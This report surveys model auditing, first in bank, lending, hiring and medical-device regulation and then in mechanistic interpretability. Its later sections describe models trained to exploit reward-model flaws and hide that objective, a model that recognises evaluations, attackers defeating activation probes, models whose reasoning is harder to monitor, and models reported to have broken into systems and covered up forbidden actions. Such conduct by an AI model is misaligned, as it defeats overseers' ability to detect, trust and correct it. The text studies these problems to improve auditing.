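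Under the Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), people with no stake in a model's approval should generally validate it. They evaluate its conceptual soundness, monitor it in use, and compare its outputs with what later happened (outcomes analysis).

Conceptual soundness means the quality of a model's design and construction. Reviewers examine the evidence behind the choice of method, data and variables, and compare the approach with alternatives. They would ask the lender with the three-term formula how it knew that people from certain postcodes repay less often, and why the penalty was 40 points rather than 10. The review also relies on evidence of how the model behaves. In a sensitivity analysis, reviewers change an input slightly and check that the output moves about as much as expected, then vary several inputs together to look for interactions.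 They also try extreme values to find where the model becomes unreliable.

In back-testing, one form of outcomes analysis, the bank compares the model's forecasts with actual results from a period that its developers did not use. Suppose a model gives each of 1,000 approved borrowers a 10% chance of default. The bank should expect about 100 defaults, and if borrowers default independently, the number will fall between roughly 81 and 119 about 95% of the time. If 130 borrowers default, the bank has to find out whether the model leaves out something important or combines the inputs wrongly, or whether the extra defaults were due to chance. The purpose is "to test the model, not individual forecast values", so nobody has to explain why a particular borrower defaulted.

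In a recession many borrowers lose their jobs at once, so their defaults are not independent, and a model that passed every back-test in good years can fail badly. Regulators warned in 2011 that risk estimates can become too optimistic in calm periods, when the data may not reflect harder times.

Back-testing also leaves out everyone the bank turned away. The bank never learns whether applicant B would have repaid, so a model that wrongly refuses good borrowers can still have an excellent record on the people it approves. The bank could measure this error by approving a random sample of the people its model rejects, but it would have to accept the extra losses.

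### What changed in April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. The new guidance keeps conceptual soundness, monitoring and outcomes analysis, but the regulators now accept that studying a model's theoretical construction may be less practical for some models than "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models". A bank that can't justify a neural network from theory can therefore apply a measure such as SHAP or compare the network's outputs with another model's.

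SR 26-2 is also much less demanding than SR 11-7. It sets no enforceable standards, and the regulators say they will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it, although they can still act if poor model management leads to a breach of the law or unsafe practices. They expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It also lets the timing of reviews depend on the model, whereas SR 11-7 called for every model to be reviewed at least once a year.

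The definition of a model is also narrower. It covers "complex" quantitative methods and excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. If the lender made up the weights in its formula, the formula could fall outside the guidance, even though the lender uses it to decide who gets a loan.

The regulators left out generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, which takes actions, calling both "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks must still choose suitable controls for them. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the change, said the regulators planned to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI. The opinion piece in American Banker agreed that SR 11-7 suited language models poorly, but objected that the regulators had removed it without a replacement. Examiners would still ask banks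 how they tested these systems.

In November the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework that deals mainly with generative and agentic AI. It uses the administration's new name for AI, "super intelligence". The framework ties the strength of controls to the consequences of failure, not to technical sophistication, so a simple program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafts. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists explainability as one factor in rating a system's risk, along with factors such as autonomy, reversibility and the effect on customers. Banks may monitor both average performance and rare events that could do serious harm. This framework creates no enforceable requirements either.

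State regulators supervise about 79% of American banks. Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that the regulators' umbrella group has published questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use.

### Canada's rules for banks and insurers

Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) includes AI in its general rules on models, *Guideline E-23*, which takes effect on 1 May 2027. The guideline applies to all federally regulated financial institutions, including insurers, and covers machine learning with no exception for generative systems. Under the guideline, institutions should have someone independent of the developers assess each model's conceptual soundness and performance, as often and as thoroughly as its risk warrants.

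OSFI says more about explanation than the American regulators do. It added guidance after institutions asked for it during the consultation. How much a bank or insurer must be able to explain depends on factors such as the model's purpose, its autonomy and its effect on customers. The reviewer checks whether the explanation is good enough for the intended use.

OSFI's *Backgrounder* confirms that the guideline prohibits no modelling approach, and an institution can approve a model with known weaknesses if it has other safeguards or can justify the decision. A Canadian insurer could therefore use an opaque model if it tested and monitored the model closely enough. The main difference from the United States is that OSFI calls the guideline's provisions expectations, while American supervisors have promised not to criticise banks for ignoring their guidance.

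### Discrimination without intent

A lender may harm one racial group more than others without using race as an input or meaning to discriminate. Lawyers call this disparate impact. If most applicants from one group live in postcodes that the lender's formula penalises, the lender will refuse them more often than other applicants with the same finances. Applicant B's refusal letter could reveal that the postcode counted, but an auditor would have to compare approval rates between groups to see the effect on the group.

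The Equal Credit Opportunity Act's Regulation B recognised such claims for almost fifty years under what lawyers call the effects test. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* explains that the test let someone challenge a neutral policy that disproportionately burdened a protected group. The lender could defend the policy by showing that it met a legitimate business need, unless a less unequal policy could reasonably have met the same need. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* dates the test's first appearance in the regulation to 1977 and describes its removal as part of a government-wide effort that followed an executive order of April 2025.

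The CFPB published the rule that removed the test on 22 April 2026, and the change took effect on 21 July. The bureau now holds that the Act does not authorise disparate-impact claims. It had received about 64,500 comments on the proposal, most of them opposed, as Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* notes. Creditors must still send refusal notices, and refused applicants are still entitled to reasons, because the rule amends the provisions on disparate impact, discouragement of applicants and special-purpose credit programmes, according to the official summary in Congress.wiki's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026). However, unequal approval rates alone no longer put a lender in breach of the amended regulation.

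The rule still forbids lenders from using a neutral factor as an intentional proxy for race or another protected characteristic. If an employee chose the postcodes to exclude a racial group, the lender has broken the law, and emails or minutes could prove it. But a neural network can find a proxy in its training data without anyone choosing it. The ban on intentional proxies probably does not cover that case, at least until someone at the lender notices the pattern and decides to keep it.

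The change may not last. According to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, it is unclear whether courts will accept the bureau's reading of the Act. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts group sued in federal court on 29 October 2026, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026). Theirs was the second such suit, according to the headline of Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. State laws and the federal Fair Housing Act may still allow disparate-impact claims, so many lenders, especially mortgage lenders, have good reason to keep measuring their approval rates.

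### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since 2023, requires the same kind of evidence in hiring. An employer may use certain automated hiring tools only if an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results.

The auditor's main task is to calculate impact ratios:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

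If a tool selects 24% of the women who apply and 40% of the men, the ratio for women is 0.24 ÷ 0.40 = 0.6. For tools that score people instead of selecting them, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the overall median. The law requires ratios for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, but not for age or disability.

Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. American federal agencies adopted a rule of thumb in 1978 that treats a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, as a sign of adverse impact. The tool in the example, with a ratio of 0.6, would fail that test, but an employer could publish the result and keep using the tool without breaching the city's law.

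How much an impact ratio shows depends partly on the number of applicants. If a tool selects 12 of 50 women and 20 of 50 men, the gap could quite plausibly be due to chance. If it selects 120 of 500 women and 200 of 500 men, chance is a very unlikely explanation. The ratio also doesn't show why the rates differ or whether the tool picks good employees. A useless tool that selected people at random would have ratios close to 1 in a large sample.

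The law's bigger problem so far has been that few employers publish audits. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. They found audit reports from only 18 and the required notices to applicants from 13. The researchers could not tell how many of the others had broken the law. It covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An employer that publishes nothing may use no such tool, may have decided that its tool isn't covered, or may be ignoring the law.

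Enforcement has also been weak. The New York State Comptroller reported in December 2025 that the responsible city agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

### Evidence for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges diagnostic software largely by its results on groups of patients. In April 2018 it authorised IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the eye for a complication of diabetes and gives a result without a doctor's interpretation. The main evidence came from a trial that enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. Michael Abràmoff, who founded the company behind the software, and colleagues reported the trial in 2018. Among the 819 participants with usable results, the software detected 87.2% of those with more than mild disease and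 correctly cleared 90.7% of the rest. The researchers had set targets of 85% and 82.5% in advance.

Most AI devices reach the American market by an easier route, in which the manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Manufacturers often test such software on stored scans instead of running a new trial. This evidence is weaker because the stored scans may be clearer than those the software will process in use, or may come from a narrower group of patients.

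Once a device is on sale, its manufacturer must tell the FDA about deaths and serious injuries the device may have caused, and about certain malfunctions. Reports of single events work better for a broken pump than for a diagnostic model. A doctor who learns of one missed tumour can't tell whether the model has got worse, since even a good model misses some. To notice that the detection rate has fallen from 87% to 80%, someone has to compare many results with the correct diagnoses. Manufacturers can also agree a plan with the FDA for future changes to a model, including the tests each new version must pass.

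A sepsis model sold by the software company Epic shows why results from one setting may not hold in another. Hospitals used the model widely without FDA review. Andrew Wong and colleagues (2021) tested it on more than 38,000 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. In pairs of one patient who developed sepsis and one who did not, the model gave the patient with sepsis the higher risk score 63% of the time, compared with the 76% to 83% that Epic had reported. At the alert level the hospital used, the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis and raised alerts for 18% of all patients. The researchers found this by comparing the model's scores with what happened to local patients, without access to its workings.

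### Can an auditor build up a picture from individual explanations?

An auditor could instead collect explanations of many individual decisions and look for faults. This works well when the fault is common. In the LIME example, the word "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages. If it was equally common in new messages, an auditor who read explanations for ten of them would have about a 92% chance of seeing at least one message with the word.

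Rare faults are a different matter. Suppose a defect affects a share p of all decisions and the auditor reads explanations of n decisions chosen at random. The chance of missing the defect entirely is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a defect affects 1 decision in 10,000, an auditor who samples 1,000 explanations will miss it about 90% of the time. The auditor would need about 30,000 explanations to have a 95% chance of encountering it at least once.

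| Share of decisions affected | Chance that 1,000 explanations miss it | Explanations needed for a 95% chance of meeting it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Less than 0.01% | About 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | About 30,000 |

A defect that affects 1 decision in 10,000 can still matter, since a lender that handles two million applications a year would make about 200 defective decisions. The figures in the table are optimistic because they assume that the explanation reveals the defect and that the auditor recognises it. If only half the affected explanations give a visible sign, the auditor needs about 60,000 explanations.

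Averaging the explanations of individual decisions is not enough to understand the whole model, because an average can hide rare but large effects. Suppose an input normally has no effect but lowers the score by 100 points in 1 case out of 10,000. Its average effect is a hundredth of a point, so it would probably be near the bottom of a ranking of inputs by average effect.

Auditors need far fewer explanations if they know where to look. If the defect occurs only among applicants with foreign addresses, who make up 1% of the total, it affects 1 in 100 of that group, and about 300 explanations from the group would be enough. Complaints, staff overrides and unusual inputs can suggest where to sample. Explanations can then help auditors work out what went wrong in the faulty cases they find.

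Some faults don't appear in individual explanations, however many the auditor reads. For instance, the lender's letters could all be truthful and never mention postcodes, but a table of approval rates by postcode would show the penalty.

### Conditions that nobody tested

Random tests of behaviour need just as many cases, but a computer can run a model on 30,000 inputs far more easily than a person can read 30,000 explanations. The difficulty is knowing which outputs are wrong. A program can check whether changing an applicant's sex changes the decision, but not whether a refused applicant would have repaid the loan.

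The arithmetic also applies only to cases like those in the sample. An auditor who samples 30,000 past applications and finds no defect can be fairly confident that the model rarely went wrong on applications of that kind. But the result doesn't show how the model will behave in a recession, in a new country or after fraudsters have learned how it works, unless the sample includes similar cases. Testing more applications of the same kind would not show this either.

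A system can behave differently when it is being tested. Volkswagen installed software in its diesel cars that recognised an official emissions test and cut pollution during it, so the cars passed in the laboratory but emitted far more on the road. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference by measuring emissions during ordinary driving. Behavioural evidence did reveal the problem, but only after someone had tested the cars under the right conditions.

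A reviewer who knows how a model works can predict its decisions in cases that no one has tried. The lender's formula adds two points for each extra thousand of income, without limit, so a reviewer can tell from the formula alone that a sufficiently rich applicant will get a loan however far over the card limit they are. To draw such conclusions about a neural network, a reviewer would need mechanistic evidence, which bank and device regulators do not generally require.

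Regulators restrict how people use a model. SR 11-7 told banks to find the range of inputs over which a model works, watch for inputs near the edge of that range, and validate the model again before using it for a new purpose. The FDA originally authorised IDx-DR only for adults with diabetes who had no earlier diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy, and only with one type of camera. Such restrictions are practical for a model that does one job, but they are much harder to write for a general-purpose language model because its users can give it almost any task.

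## How far can researchers understand a large language model as a whole?

Testers can't try every task that users might give a language model, so researchers in mechanistic interpretability hope to predict how it will behave on the rest by finding out how it produces its answers. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network's decision-making as knowing its mechanisms well enough to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal, such as controlling it more precisely.

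Predicting a large language model's behaviour on any input would require a nearly complete account of how the model works. Controlling one behaviour can require far less, and most of the field's practical successes so far have come from very incomplete knowledge.

### What would a complete account contain?

A complete account would do for a language model what the three-term formula does for the lender. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) describes the goal as reading a network the way people read a computer program. The account would list the network's parts, state what each one does and how it affects the others, and hold in every context, not only for the prompts researchers studied. Sharkey and colleagues divide the work into three steps: breaking the network into simpler parts, forming hypotheses about what they do, and testing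 those hypotheses.

A model's most obvious parts are its neurons, which each compute one activation, but many neurons seem to have several unrelated functions. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a network has more concepts to represent than neurons, so it stores each concept as a pattern across many neurons, and the patterns overlap.

Even a perfect list of concepts might not be enough to understand a language model as a whole. The model's parts pass information through a shared channel with limited room, so two unrelated parts can appear strongly connected. Turner and colleagues call such connections interference weights, and define them as irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. Someone reading the weights like code would mistake them for part of how the model works. Anthropic researchers had already noticed that many connections in the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku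 model went unused across millions of words because the parts they linked were never active together. To study the problem, Turner and colleagues trained a language model with a single layer.

A network may also use a procedure that no person would think of. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small network that learned modular addition, the kind used on a clock face. People would add and carry, but the network used Fourier transforms, which represent numbers as waves, and researchers worked this out only afterwards. Some image models identified fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them. A reviewer who looked inside these models only for the concepts a person would use could miss what they were doing.

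### Probes

A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations. Researchers first collect activations from examples they have labelled, such as true and false statements. They then fit a formula, usually

p = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the list of activations at one layer, w and b are numbers learned from the examples, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The output p is the estimated probability that the concept is present.

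An accurate probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. Suppose a bank has a language model read loan applications, and a probe can predict from the model's activations whether the applicant lives in a certain postcode. The probe may succeed simply because the model has just read the address, even if the postcode has no effect on the model's recommendation. Researchers can test for an effect by changing the activations along w, the direction the probe uses, and seeing whether the recommendation changes. If it doesn't, they should drop the claim that the model relies on postcode information in that direction. If the probe fails on applications written in another style, they should also doubt that it detects postcodes at all.

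Another check is to run the same analysis on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) report in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that probes, and even methods that test causes, can produce plausible explanations of random networks. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Using the standard statistics of the time, they found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to emotional scenes.

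Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 show how intervening on a model's activations can add to behavioural evidence. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that the model took the misaligned action in none of 100 scenarios designed to elicit it, but said in more than 80% of them that it suspected a test. Anthropic's researchers looked for directions in the activations that might represent this suspicion. Some were as simple as the difference between the activations for a sentence introducing a fictional scenario and one introducing a real scenario. The researchers then steered the model away from the suspicion by adding or subtracting these directions while it ran. The steered model mentioned tests less often. It took the misaligned action in 0 to 5% of cases under most settings, and in up to 8 or 9% with some directions.

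Steering along random directions had neither effect, so the result probably doesn't come from just disturbing the network. The result also doesn't show that the model was scheming. Anthropic thought recognising a test mostly reminded the model of its principles, and the steered model's worst rate was no higher than its predecessor's, at about 11%. But an auditor who relied on the original test would have recorded a rate of zero.

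Probes may also fail if a model has learned to evade them. Henry cites an experiment by Bailey and colleagues in which attackers reduced a probe's detection rate to zero, although they needed access to the probe or control over the model's training.

### Sparse autoencoders

To train a probe, someone must already have a concept in mind. A sparse autoencoder is meant to find concepts that nobody has listed. It is a second network, trained to copy the first network's activations while using only a few of its own units at a time. Given a list of activations x, it computes

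f = ReLU(W₁x + b₁) and x̂ = W₂f + b₂

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The list f usually has many more entries than x, but nearly all of them are zero for any given word. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|fᵢ|

The squared term is the reconstruction error, the gap between the real activations and the copy. The sum penalises the use of many features, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. A higher λ gives explanations with fewer features, which are easier to read, but makes the copy less accurate.

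Researchers can build a dictionary of a model's features, each with its own direction in the activations. They read the passages that activate a feature most strongly and give it a label, such as "legal language". They can refute the label by finding legal texts that don't activate the feature, or other texts, such as recipes, that do. A label may also fail on new data. In 2021, researchers found a neuron in the language model BERT that seemed to respond to one simple concept, but the pattern disappeared on another dataset.

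Even a correct label doesn't show that the feature affects the model's output. If turning the feature up or down has no effect on the output, or a different effect from the one the label suggests, the researchers have misunderstood its role. The features may also partly reflect the autoencoder rather than the model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists known failures, including features that never activate, duplicate features, and features that change when researchers repeat the training from different random numbers.

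### Circuits

A circuit is a group of parts in a model and the connections through which they produce a behaviour. Researchers compare prompts that trigger the behaviour with similar prompts that don't, and try to diagram what causes the difference. They test the diagram by switching parts off, steering them, or replacing their activations with those from the other prompts.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a small example, which the company compares to results a colleague might share at a lab meeting. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 two-choice questions in a set. When the researchers added a statement that the user intended harm, its accuracy fell to 48.1%, about the same as guessing. They traced the fall to attention, the mechanism a language model uses to draw on earlier parts of a text. Features that detect harm interacted with a feature for refusal, and the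 parts of the network that normally pick out the right option stopped attending to it. Turning down that one refusal feature raised accuracy to 93%.

The researchers would have had to abandon this explanation if accuracy had stayed near 48% in the test, or if turning down an unrelated feature had worked just as well. The explanation still doesn't account for about nine questions and covers only one behaviour in one format.

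In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers spent months finding the parts of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, that handled one task. When they slightly changed the task's format, those parts performed worse, so other parts must have been involved too.

### The hidden-objective game

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether auditors could discover an objective that a model's makers had hidden. They first trained a model on invented documents about flaws in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. One supposed flaw was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit some of these flaws. It also began exploiting others that it had encountered only in the documents, which suggested that it had acquired a general objective of doing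 whatever it believed reward models favour. They also trained it not to reveal this objective.

Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective or how the model had been trained. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the objective. They used sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to make the model reveal the objective, and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only exchange messages with the model and did not find the objective.

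The game showed that an audit can uncover a hidden objective, at least when auditors have generous access. It is weaker evidence about which kind of access they need, because the only team without the weights also had no training data. The data included the documents about reward models, so a team that searched it well could have learned a lot without looking inside the network.

### Auditing benchmarks in 2026

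In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) extended this idea from one model to 56. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country, in versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B. They planted each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations that displayed it or with documents that described it. They then trained each model not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method.

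The auditor was itself an AI agent, built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by late-2026 standards. It could always chat with the target, and in most trials it had one extra tool. After each investigation it made ten guesses about the planted behaviour and succeeded if any was right.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the target continue raw text, with a helper model writing varied prompts | 58.0% |
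| Having the target write the user's next message, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the target's answer for it, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Steering the target towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools are black-box tools, which use only the model's inputs and outputs. Without the helper model, they did no better than ordinary chat. White-box tools, which read or change activations, raised the average success rate slightly, from 40.2% to 46.9%, on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model, although they had helped teams in the 2025 game.

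The agent may be part of the reason. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent could fail even when a tool turned up useful evidence, because it seldom used the tool, couldn't separate the evidence from noise, or didn't form a hypothesis from it. The benchmark therefore measures how well a tool works for one particular auditor, and a better auditor might learn more from the same activations.

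The results also depend on how the researchers planted the behaviour. With the best tool, the agent succeeded more than 80% of the time on models trained on documents. On models trained on conversations, most of the tool's advantage disappeared if the models had also received the stronger training against confession. An objective that emerged by accident during ordinary training might not resemble either kind of planted behaviour. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether tools that help with planted behaviours will also help with natural ones.

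A real auditor has a harder job in another respect. The agent in AuditBench started from the fact that there was something to find, and it could make nine wrong guesses without penalty. A list of ten accusations about each model, at least nine of them false, would be of little use to a regulator.

Access to a model's internals (white-box access) should matter most when the model's own account can't be trusted. *Pando* (2026) tests this with models that explain themselves truthfully, falsely or not at all. When the explanations were truthful, questioning the model worked at least as well as every white-box method tested. White-box access helped only when the tool singled out the features that affected the decision. Newer tools may do better. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) reports that agents with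 a tool for translating activations into text beat other agents on an auditing benchmark, even without the training data.

### How much of a model do the descriptions cover?

Researchers can measure how much of a layer a sparse autoencoder captures by replacing the layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and running the model. The model then predicts text less well because it lacks whatever the autoencoder missed. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing a single layer's activations this way, using the best autoencoders of the time, usually reduced a model to the level of one trained with less than a tenth, or even less than a hundredth, of the computing power. To describe a circuit that runs through the whole network, researchers may have to replace many layers at once, which could make the predictions even worse.

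Published scores often looked much better than this because of how researchers calculated them. For example, a model's prediction error might be 2.0 normally, 2.4 when the autoencoder's copy replaces a layer's output, and 10 when that output is deleted. The copy then recovers (10 − 2.4) ÷ (10 − 2.0) = 95% of what the layer contributes. But further improvements take much more compute as the error falls, so lowering it from 2.4 to 2.0 may have taken most of the compute used to train the model.

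Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire thinks the field has been studying the wrong parts. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that superposition was a misreading of the early evidence and that most neurons make sense by themselves. In 2023 the outlook was poor. When Anthropic rated neurons in a small language model on a 14-point scale, the median neuron scored 0, and an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started could interpret about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a much newer model, Cammarata now estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and only 2–4% are not yet understood. (The figures count a neuron's positive and negative activations separately.)

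On this view, many neurons seemed incoherent because they learn to detect new things associated with what they already detect. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the end result might think the neuron did two unrelated jobs. Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1, the image classifier in which researchers had found curve detectors, with more modern architectural features. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99–100% of those in the new version's last layer were.

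In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what activates each neuron in a language model and what the neuron contributes to the model's output. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron responded to two seemingly unrelated questions, one about password-cracking software and one about the Gospels, but in both cases it was adding the name "John" (the software is called John the Ripper).

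These results seriously challenge the pessimists, but they are early. Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on what counts as one job rather than two, and on whether weak activations are included. Henry notes that the essay's example from a model with trillions of parameters is, in Cammarata's words, "a hand-picked slice". The percentages also measure how many neurons have a recognisable job, not how well those jobs together predict what the model will do, so they don't contradict Bushnaq's estimate. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons, so even 2% of them is more than 30,000.

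### Finding one mechanism does not rule out another

A supervisor may want to know that a model has no hidden objective, or that it does not penalise people for their postcode. It is much harder to support a claim that a mechanism is absent than a claim that one exists.

Suppose researchers find that a circuit in a lending network lowers the scores of applicants from certain postcodes. When they switch it off, the difference between postcodes disappears in their test cases, which shows that the circuit caused the difference in those cases. But a separate circuit might penalise the same people based on their surnames, and become active only for loans larger than any in the test.

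Backup mechanisms can hide a circuit's role even when the inputs stay the same. If either of two circuits can produce a refusal alone, switching off just one doesn't stop the refusal, and the but-for test fails as it did for Alice, the woman with bad credit. To find the pair, a researcher would have to switch off both at once, and a network with 1,000 parts has 499,500 pairs to try, as well as larger combinations. When researchers remove one part of a language model, others often compensate, and Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a single fact wrong.

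Méloux and colleagues add that several explanations may fit the same evidence equally well. They recommend treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, comparing it with explicit alternatives, and reporting how uncertain it is.

A failed search for a hidden objective is useful evidence if auditors know how often their methods succeed. Suppose 10% of models of a certain kind have a hidden behaviour, and an audit finds it 58% of the time, as the best tool in AuditBench does, with no false alarms. After a clean audit, the chance that the model has a hidden behaviour falls from 10% to about 4.5%. Nobody knows how often audits find objectives that no one planted, so auditors can't yet do this calculation for a frontier model with any confidence.

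### Are language models too complex to explain this way?

Some critics think the search for mechanisms was a mistake from the start. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that language models are complex systems, like the weather, in which countless weak interactions produce the behaviour of the whole. Meteorologists forecast rain without following individual molecules, and the paper argues that researchers should likewise study patterns across many neurons instead of building an explanation up from the smallest parts.

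They also point out that the weights of a frontier model take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind might be a paragraph long, or less than a kilobyte. The explanation would be at least a billion times smaller than the model. They suggest that if so short a summary could capture what the model does, developers could probably have built a far smaller model.

But a model's size is mainly an argument against explanations short enough to memorise. Engineers understand an airliner through documents that no single person has read in full, and they look up the part they need. An explanation of one behaviour can be short because it leaves out everything else, as with the refusal feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A full account of a language model might have millions of entries, and Cammarata expects AI agents to run many of the experiments needed to write it. Overseers would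 then have to decide how far to trust those agents.

Hendrycks and Hiscott support their case with the field's record up to May 2025, including the BERT neuron, the work on Chinchilla, and explanations of image classifiers that barely changed when researchers scrambled the networks' weights. Cammarata replies that the early models were messy, for reasons that later designs happened to fix, and that the tools were poor. If the audits of Qwen3-32B prove reliable, the old failures are weaker evidence about current models than they seemed.

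The methods have also had some use, as the work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows. However, Hendrycks and Hiscott could fairly cite that result in support of their own view, because it came from an approach close to the one they recommend. The researchers steered the model along a pattern spread across many neurons, with little idea of the mechanism behind it.

Hendrycks and Hiscott's point about rare cases is harder to answer. A summary tends to leave out the exceptions, which are often the dangerous ones. But a broad pattern, such as a direction for honesty, is also a summary, so the objection applies as much to their alternative as to circuits. Only a nearly complete account of the model would avoid it.

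### Why two leading teams changed direction

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, but lost confidence in them before it gave up the larger goal. The team expected a classifier built from a few readable features to work better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary probe, but this was largely false. Autoencoders also did poorly at removing knowledge from a model, and they were worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' requests. In March 2025 the team announced that it was giving them lower priority.

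In December 2025 the team went further. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, announced that it had moved from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely to what they call pragmatic interpretability. The team now picks a safety problem, finds a measurable task that stands in for it, and tries the simplest methods first. They gave several reasons:

- Progress towards complete reverse-engineering had disappointed them, and the errors in autoencoders' copies showed "no signs of going away".
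- Most existing techniques struggled with the behaviour that now matters most, in which large models reason at length and act in complicated environments.
- Newer models did things worth studying directly, such as recognising tests.
- They thought human-level AI might be only two to five years away, and wanted results that would arrive in time.

Nanda and colleagues still regard trying to understand the whole model as one bet among several, and they recommend autoencoders for discovering things nobody thought to look for. But they point out that, despite all the effort the field had put into autoencoders, in the work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 they did no better than a direction taken from a single pair of prompts.

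Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) make a similar complaint in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, arguing that the field should judge its findings by the decisions they make possible. They cite a benchmark in which prompting and further training often controlled language models better than interpretability methods did. At a 2025 workshop on practical uses of interpretability, 21.8% of submitted papers drew criticism from at least one reviewer for not being practical enough.

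The change has critics. In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one researcher objected that great discoveries usually come from open-ended curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could not have planned their discoveries by predicting the benefits. Another replied that most progress is incremental. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that once researchers judge methods by whether they beat simpler ones at a task, the methods that score well will survive, whether or not they produce understanding.

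Measurable tasks can also test understanding, since researchers can use an explanation to predict what a model will do and then check the prediction. But these tasks mostly cover problems people have already thought of. A supervisor who wants help with a known problem, such as models that recognise when they are being tested, should therefore welcome a shift toward such tasks, while one who hopes to certify that a model has no hidden objective has more reason to regret it.

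Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar move on 3 December 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that the team had mainly aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into parts. It now concentrates on work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with some basic research. A complete account had proved difficult, while translating activations into text was going well.

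Lindsey gives immediate needs more weight than Google DeepMind's team did. Overseers have relied heavily on reading what models write as they reason, but Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Anthropic already runs monitors based on its models' internal activity, though Lindsey's team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. Anthropic's models have also broken into real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. The team therefore spends more of its time on investigations, which often depend on what was happening inside a model when it acted.

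## Can anyone say why a language model took one particular action?

Several tools from mechanistic interpretability can help explain why a model took one particular action. Some trace the steps behind a single output, and others describe the model's activations at a single point in a text. An explanation can therefore be both a causal account of one case and a study of mechanisms, so overseers don't always have to choose between the two.

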